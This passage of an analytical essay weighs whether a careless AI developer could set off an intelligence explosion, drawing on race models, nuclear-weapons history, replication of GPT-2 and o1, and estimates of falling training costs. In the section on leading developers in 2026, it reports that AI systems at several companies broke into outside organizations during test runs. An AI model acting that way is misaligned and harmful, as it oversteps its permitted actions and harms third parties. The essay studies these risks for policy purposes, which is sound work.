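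Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset a strong pressure to conform. The objection seems a fair defence of acting alone in general, but it's much less reassuring about an action that nobody could undo.

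### How a race affects care

So far, each developer's risk has been the same whoever else is in the field, but developers may take less care because they have rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

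A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team can gain a lot by skimping when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

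s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following results for μ = 2 and e = 1:

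| What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. A team that knows it is ahead can be careful, unless it also knows that a rival is close behind. But the risk can also be lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, it is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second.

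More teams don't always increase the risk either. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams "strictly" increase it when nobody knows anyone's capability, but by their formula the risk stays at zero until n exceeds μ/e. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts it from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

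The race model has a single winner, so extra teams affect the risk only by changing how much safety the winner gives up. In the earlier formulas, each extra developer adds another chance for something to go wrong. Both effects could apply if other teams kept building powerful systems after the first team had succeeded.

Tan's model has only two players, but it suggests that fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race. Suppose an AI launched now would be safe with probability π. A safe AI is worth V to whoever launches it first and nothing to the other player. A launch costs I, and each player loses D in a catastrophe. The one who launches expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the one who waits expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so a player does better to launch whenever πV is greater than I.

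For example, if π is 50%, I is 1 and D is 10, each player would rather launch than let the other do so once V is above 2. But the expected losses from a launch outweigh the expected gains until V is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

A player that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe launch at 50% and its rival's at 40%, then with D at 10 it would launch for any positive V. Taking the danger seriously may therefore lead a developer to race.

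The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the other player will launch, with the same risk, when you don't. If both players would wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, so its size matters again. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the stage before a race begins. In their model, the players can settle into mutual restraint if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. So the choice for real developers depends on whether they expect their rivals to hold back.

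### The leading developers in 2026

The leading developers' behaviour in 2026 is neither clearly careful nor clearly careless, although people who worry about a careless developer often imagine a latecomer who takes risks that careful leaders would refuse.

Anthropic's policy used to require it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is roughly what the race models predict, since they assume that a developer's care depends partly on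 its rivals.

One developer's retreat from its commitments may also make others less willing to commit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic did slow down later in the year, however, even without a pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The six-week training delay was much shorter than the old policy could have required. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. He still considers a general pause in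 AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

Between July and September of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had breached three organizations. A failure that is very rare in any one run can still happen if a company does enough runs.

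None of these intrusions was an intelligence explosion, and they don't give us a value for p. They do show that the risk from well-resourced developers who say they care about safety isn't zero. Four companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests that their risks are linked. Developers have also learned something. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

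It's harder to say how the leaders compare with less careful developers. Anthropic found its intrusions because it looked for them, and Google disclosed its own only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A developer that doesn't look, or that reporters don't question, could have a worse record that nobody knows about. But if the leaders themselves pose a substantial risk, one of them could set off an intelligence explosion before falling costs bring in any latecomers, and keeping the know-how secret wouldn't prevent it.

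## How know-how spreads and what publication leaves out

Some of the know-how for building AI is public, since anyone can read the papers behind today's language models. But a team that had read them all would still lack much of what OpenAI or Anthropic knows. People who expect a careless latecomer to set off an intelligence explosion assume that the know-how becomes public and stays public. Whether missing know-how would stop a latecomer depends on which kinds are missing.

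### Five layers of know-how

Published principles are general ideas, such as the structure of a neural network. Code implements these ideas so that a computer can run them. Training recipes are details that companies keep private, such as how to mix the data, which settings keep a large training run stable, and which promising tricks failed. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that written instructions don't convey. Developers use all four to produce finished weights.

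A recipe can be secret without being tacit. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on impersonally, for example in a computer file. A thief can copy a secret recipe in seconds, but tacit knowledge takes longer to spread because a newcomer has to learn it from someone who has it or work it out again.

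| Layer | How it travels | How fast | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Papers, talks, independent discovery | Days after publication | No |
| Code | Public release, leaks | Minutes to copy | Not once others have copies |
| Unpublished recipes | Staff moves, theft, rediscovery | Minutes if stolen, months or years if rediscovered | No, but they go out of date |
| Tacit skill | Working with people who have it, trial and error | Months to years | No, but it fades if people stop practising |
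| Finished weights | Open release, theft | Hours to download | Not once outsiders have copies |

Researchers who change jobs take recipes and tacit skill with them. A court can order them to return files, but it can't make them forget which experiments failed. Some also take files. In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

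Someone who has a model's trained weights can use the model without knowing how to train it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan. The people who downloaded them got only the models Meta had trained, and would still have had to learn how to train a model themselves to build a much better one.

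### A bomb designed from open sources

Nuclear weapons design provides a well-documented test of whether public knowledge is enough. In May 1964 a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb from open sources. A third joined the following year. According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the aim was to see whether a few capable people could produce a credible design without classified information. The "Nth country" was whichever country might want a bomb next.

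The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and technical support. They had to put their technical questions in writing, so that an expert's reaction couldn't give them a hint. By December 1966, after three person-years of work, they had finished designing a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. They had chosen it partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium bomb, which they thought they could have designed much sooner.

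The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the physicists later heard their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, calculations by Livermore's reviewers disagreed with the designers', but censors have removed so much of the reviewers' critique that it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement was.

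The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the design wouldn't have stopped a determined country, but much weaker evidence that the country could have built the bomb. The blog post *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) notes that the physicists never had to produce plutonium, cast explosives or assemble anything. According to an estimate in one of the project's appendices, a plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

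The designers were in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the wartime scientists had not. Still, they had trouble seeing what they were missing. They once thought a final design was a month or two away, and later said they would have submitted a cruder one if they had known how long the remaining work would take. They reached what they called "a completely new level of understanding" only by doing that work.

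### What the blueprints left out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of bomb projects to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to turning a design into a weapon. They say that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world would, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Textbooks would still explain the physics, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the skill.

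MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines* includes a version of their study. He describes how badly the Manhattan Project's leaders underestimated the practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that building a bomb would be easy once they had enough plutonium. Less than three years later the Los Alamos laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. They had to learn, for example, how to mould high explosives without cracks or bubbles, and how to set them off at many points at almost the same time.

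The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviets, gave them a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. They still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. It did give the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

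More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. Britain's bomb project took five years, and in its last months the team was using adhesive tape to fill gaps between pieces of explosive.

These delays don't measure tacit skill alone. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and Britain had less money and trouble getting skilled staff released from other work. MacKenzie also reports evidence against a strong version of his own view. The first test in every overseas programme seems to have succeeded, including those of France and China, whose designers had no significant personal contact with an earlier successful team. Missing skill slowed countries down but did not stop them. (Livermore's own first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read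 Los Alamos's records. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new.)

Caution also caused some of the delay. The British could not simply copy the American bomb, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board, so they changed the design. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. A less careful AI developer might likewise need less skill, because it would not have to make its system reliable or secure.

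In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Ritchie (2023) takes up the idea of uninvention and argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons. Letting tacit knowledge decay is only part of this. A country that wants a bomb has to build such a network. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what it would need besides the will, including fissile material, chemists, processing plants, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project.

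### Copying GPT-2 and o1

AI developers have copied one another much faster than nuclear states did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the largest version for several months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. By August two master's students at Brown University had trained and released their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, notes that OpenAI's delay could work only if such models were hard to replicate.

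The students could start from OpenAI's description of its method, a version of the model it had released that was about half the size of the largest, and similar models published by other groups. *Wired* reported that they used an estimated $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google gave them free.

They still lacked some practical knowledge, as did everyone else who tried. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another replicator's account from the same year, describes confusing manuals and undocumented faults on Google's specialised chips, which the replicator had to sort out by trial and error. Acquiring this tacit skill took one determined person some frustrating weeks or months, compared with years for a national bomb programme.

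Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since found much cheaper ways to train such models. In May 2024 he released code that could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). In October 2025 he published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train and run a small chatbot. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that 12 hours of training on rented chips, costing about $290, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2.

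By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed three hours and $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that training GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000, so the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. Other people had made most of these improvements, and he could use them because they were published or sold.

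The $73 covers one successful run but none of the experiments that led to it. GPT-2 is also far too weak to do AI research. The example does show that an expert can turn skill into code, since people can run Karpathy's program without his extensive knowledge of training models.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning system o1. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it kept the recipe secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper explaining the method.

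DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000. That figure understates what a newcomer would need to spend, because R1 started from V3, a large model that DeepSeek had already built. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at nearly $6 million. Neither figure includes failed experiments, staff or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek was also one of the more capable AI companies before it started work on R1. Like the Livermore physicists, it knew that its goal was achievable, and it learned roughly where to look from OpenAI's announcement.

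### Where software differs from bombs

The nuclear comparison holds best for the largest training runs. Bomb designers told MacKenzie that even their best computer programs couldn't predict an explosion from basic physics, so they had to adjust the programs to match past tests. AI researchers also can't work out from theory exactly how a large model will turn out, so they rely on experiments. A run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that a small run never does, and few people outside the leading companies have had the chance to practise on one that large.

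The nuclear comparison holds less well for nearly all smaller AI projects. An AI engineer can change a line of code and see the effect within minutes or hours, without handling plutonium or building a factory. Code can be copied perfectly for almost nothing, whereas the Soviets had to make their own explosives even with Fuchs's diagram. When a model's weights are released openly, anyone who only wants to run it can download the finished model and skip the step from blueprint to working device, which took the Soviet and British teams years.

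Uninvention also looks less likely. AI companies could lose some of their skill at very large training runs if their teams broke up for a decade. But the published code, papers and weights would still be on computers around the world, and hobbyists would still be practising on small models. So the premise that know-how stays public holds for the published layers. How soon the other layers become public depends on what the companies choose to reveal and how well they guard the rest.

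### What the leading companies still publish

Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that most leading AI developers were then highly open, though not completely. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The companies allowed this partly to recruit talented researchers, who preferred employers that let them make their names by publishing.

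This changed once language models became valuable products. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the researchers revised the questions in between. They found companies particularly secretive about training data and compute.

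Even when leading developers keep a method secret, a follower can work it out and publish it. OpenAI withheld the recipe for o1, but within months DeepSeek published its recipe for a similar model. Secrecy therefore delays publication only until a developer willing to publish the method works it out. That delay may matter, but it shrinks as the number of capable developers grows.

### Whom publication helps

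The case for publishing dangerous knowledge comes largely from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the maker and later the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this works. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

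In other fields publication can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself from one. Shevlane and Dafoe think the same is true of much AI misuse, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't fix.

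They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, not the economic and scientific benefits of open research, which could outweigh the harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the biggest difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the skill to use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. A new insight mainly helps skilled researchers who couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

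Shevlane and Dafoe mostly discuss deliberate attacks, but they suggest that their framework also applies to people who use a technology negligently. For an intelligence explosion, the developer to worry about would then be a company with plenty of chips and competent engineers but no working recipe. Publishing the recipe could enable such a company to start an intelligence explosion, even if it made no difference to a hobbyist. Whoever developed the recipe could also delay publication until the method was safer, which could help with negligent users but not with someone who wants to do harm.

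A researcher may feel free to publish a result because a rival will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for the field, but a company that gains from publishing first can ignore it.

Bostrom is more concerned about how openness affects a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of work after the rest is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a rival pass, perhaps a less careful one. Shared code could also give rival systems the same flaw.

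It is less clear who would be in charge if AI research were open. Openness makes computing power more important, which favours governments and rich companies. But if people already had enough computing power and needed only one more idea, a small group that found it could combine it with what was already public and trigger an intelligence explosion. In a closed world, the group would have to discover everything else as well.

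Bostrom doesn't conclude that secrecy is best. Openness spreads the benefits of AI sooner and makes it harder for one developer to take them all. This was one of OpenAI's original purposes, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, thought the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that many people reasonably fear a world in which a few hold the power to create AGI and choose its values. Open publication also lets outsiders see what companies are working on, which they need to know to hold those companies to account.

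Bostrom thinks that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is probably good, but that openness about source code and scientific findings could make a race to develop AI more dangerous. A company can publish how it tests for dangerous behaviour without publishing how to train the model. But safety information is sometimes hard to separate from information that advances capabilities, because a good test of what a system can do also helps its developer improve it.

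### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may now be able to do some of the work that used to require an experienced engineer. In 2025 OpenAI tested this with PaperBench, in which agents had to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with PhD-level training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Agents have improved greatly since then, so their score is out of date, but the human score still suggests that even experts have to work out a lot for themselves when all they have is the paper.

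In a later example, Karpathy reported in March 2026 that he had left an agent to experiment with nanochat's training code for about two days. It found about 20 changes that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, even though he had already tuned the code by hand. The agent worked by trial and error, much as the GPT-2 replicator had in 2019, but it could run without breaks.

It also had unusually favourable conditions. Karpathy had supplied working code, a clear score to improve and a model small enough to test in minutes. A developer trying to reconstruct the secret recipe for a leading system would have none of these at first, and each full-scale experiment could cost millions of dollars. Agents greatly reduce the labour of trial and error but still need chips to run the trials, so they help most when a developer has plenty of compute but lacks skill.

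People who downloaded LLaMA's weights got a program that could write text, but they still had to learn how to train a better one. If a future model can do the work of a skilled AI researcher, anyone who downloads or steals its weights will also get much of the tacit skill of AI research.

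## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A developer who can't get a finished model has to train one, and the cost limits how many developers can. A careless latecomer could therefore set off an intelligence explosion only if that cost fell to what they could afford. Training costs have fallen quickly so far, but researchers disagree widely about the rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would stay constant until costs got that low.

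### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the fall with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in compute. Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and the function f_h uses it to convert the investment into a compute budget b:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithms then turn the budget into performance p, which is something measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word:

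p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. On a graph of performance against investment, the curve slopes upward because more money buys more performance, and each year's curve lies above the previous year's.

On the new curve, the same investment buys higher performance (the performance effect), and the same performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The two effects occur together because an upward-sloping curve that moves up also moves to the left.

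Suppose performance rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute. A leader who spends $1 billion is two points ahead of a follower who spends $10 million. If efficiency improves a hundredfold, the follower reaches the leader's old performance, but the leader also gains two points and stays two points ahead.

The access effect matters more for an intelligence explosion if there is some fixed level of performance at which AI can take over AI research. A follower would then need to reach only that level, however far ahead the leader was. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to reach any new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals. They add that even if the leaders chose not to deploy a model they recognised as uncontrollable, the ability to build one would keep spreading, which would greatly increase the risk that somebody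 eventually did. This closely resembles the argument about a careless developer.

Their basic model assumes that each developer spends the same amount every year, has equal access to new chips and algorithms, and can use only the models it trains. They relax these assumptions later in the paper. In reality, leading companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, so a follower may pay more than the leader for the same performance.

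Followers can also catch up completely if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending could improve them very little. Some dangerous capabilities may have needed little compute from the start. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute used for the language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

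### Three costs that fell

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The cost fell about 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year.

Two other trends reported in Pilz and colleagues' paper roughly explain the size of the fall. The price performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, which cut the cost by a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, which cut the cost by a further factor of 40. Multiplied together, these factors give a 160-fold fall.

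GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year. The 600-fold fall that Karpathy reported for GPT-2 was slower, at about 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

Hardware's contribution has been fairly steady. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, slightly faster than doubling every two years. Algorithms have contributed more, but their contribution is much harder to measure.

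### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year, so reaching the same performance a year later took about a third of the compute. This estimate covers only pre-training, and with updated data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

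Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later estimated about 6×. A single test is a poor guide to long-run progress, because models can go from failing most of it to passing most of it within months. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. To separate software from compute, they used the equation

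C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, then used it to work out b for the other models. The yearly gain is the increase in compute that would have raised capability as much as that year's improvement in b did.

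The answer depends heavily on k. If k is half as large, the same rise in b corresponds to a 36× gain instead of 6×. The main estimate of k is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the range for the yearly gain is 2× to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took various scores on an index of ten tests and tracked the least training compute that had reached each one. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year, and by about 60× a year in an average weighted by his own judgment.

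Scher uses "catch-up progress" to mean how fast a capability gets cheaper after someone first reaches it. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how fast better algorithms improve the best models. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can train on the outputs of stronger models and know that their goal is achievable. It is also the more relevant rate for a careless latecomer.

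Scher's estimate is very uncertain, however. His yearly gains ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, depending on the score. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of Ho's, argued that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. He also suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their performance, made later models look unusually efficient. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the two models weren't the main cause.

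Scher and Shah disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, though he thought test scores exaggerated the gains because companies increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach a particular test score would fall 20-fold, and Shah predicted about 13-fold. These forecasts seem a better guide to catch-up than the headline figure of 60×, although both concern test scores rather than the ability to do research.

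Another problem is that companies with better algorithms often use more compute too, so a study that assumes everyone has equally good algorithms at any given time can easily credit the wrong cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that, after correcting for this, progress might turn out to be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated, or faster. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the article's author, Anson Ho, worked on both the 3× and the 6× estimates. He now guesses about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. His guess is higher than those estimates partly because he includes post-training, which the earlier studies mostly missed.

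Other work from 2026 hasn't narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60×. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He gives half the weight to the cost of running models, which matters most for his question of how much research a fixed stock of chips can do.

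*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that all come to roughly 3× or 4× a year. But one measures pre-training, another is based on the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so their agreement is only weak evidence that any one of these rates is really 3×.

### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and that hardware price performance doubles every two years, or improves by about 1.41 times a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the cost after t years is

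$1 billion / (1.41 × a)^t

The table applies this to different estimates of a. It is an illustration, since nobody knows what a system able to start an intelligence explosion would cost, and it assumes that each rate stays constant.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Source of the rate | Cost after two years | Years to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Better chips alone | $500 million | 20 |
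| 2.5× | Tadepalli | $80 million | 5.5 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | $56 million | 4.8 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | $14 million | 3.2 |
| 16× | Scher, median | $2 million | 2.2 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | $140,000 | 1.6 |

The highest algorithmic rate is 24 times the lowest, but the time to reach $1 million differs only by a factor of about 3.5. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost falls a thousandfold in under six years, compared with 20 years from better chips alone. So if the rates held, the careless-developer argument wouldn't depend on the highest estimates, but it would still depend on algorithms continuing to improve and followers being able to use the improvements.

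The starting price could well be higher, because the leading developers keep spending more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier.

This means that new capabilities first appear at higher prices, though old ones don't become more expensive. A capability that started at $10 billion would take about one year longer to reach $1 million at the 6× rate, and 1.6 years longer at 3×. Higher spending would also produce the capability sooner, so the latecomer might not wait any longer overall.

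### Gains that depend on scale

The rates may not hold for training runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the estimate of 3× a year, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with modern components removed and measured how much more compute these needed to match the intact models.

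Most of the components saved less than half the compute. Combining the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying their separate effects would give. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then looked for improvements that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

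Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold when they extrapolate to the size of leading models in 2023. They attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Because gains multiply, they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20%, though it noted that this could be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to use more compute.

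If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest developers have gained more from algorithmic progress than small ones. The fall in a capability's cost may also slow over time. Each improvement shrinks the training run needed for that capability, and the next scale-dependent improvement saves a smaller share of the compute on a smaller run. Suppose algorithms improve 6× a year until the $1 billion capability costs about $32 million (halfway to $1 million in proportional terms), and 1.5× a year after that. The whole fall would then take 6.2 years instead of 3.2.

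GPT-2 fits this pattern. Its cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, and if chips contributed their usual 1.4-fold, everything else contributed only about 1.8-fold. This is a single case, and GPT-2 is small by today's standards, but the data cover seven years and a fall approaching a thousandfold.

The dependence on scale also suggests that some apparent algorithmic progress comes from growing budgets. A design invented in 2017 can seem to become more efficient every year just because developers use it in larger training runs. In that case, measured progress would slow if leading developers stopped increasing their spending, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

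The evidence for this is still limited. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results across five orders of magnitude of compute and didn't run experiments on better data or post-training.

Better data could explain much of the remaining efficiency gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and progress of 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large, but developers have also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and material written by other models. Ho thinks data quality and scale both matter, but that better data more likely explains why models kept improving over the past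 year without much growth in training compute. If he is right, small developers may benefit more than the results on scale suggest, provided they can get the data.

### What the price of a training run leaves out

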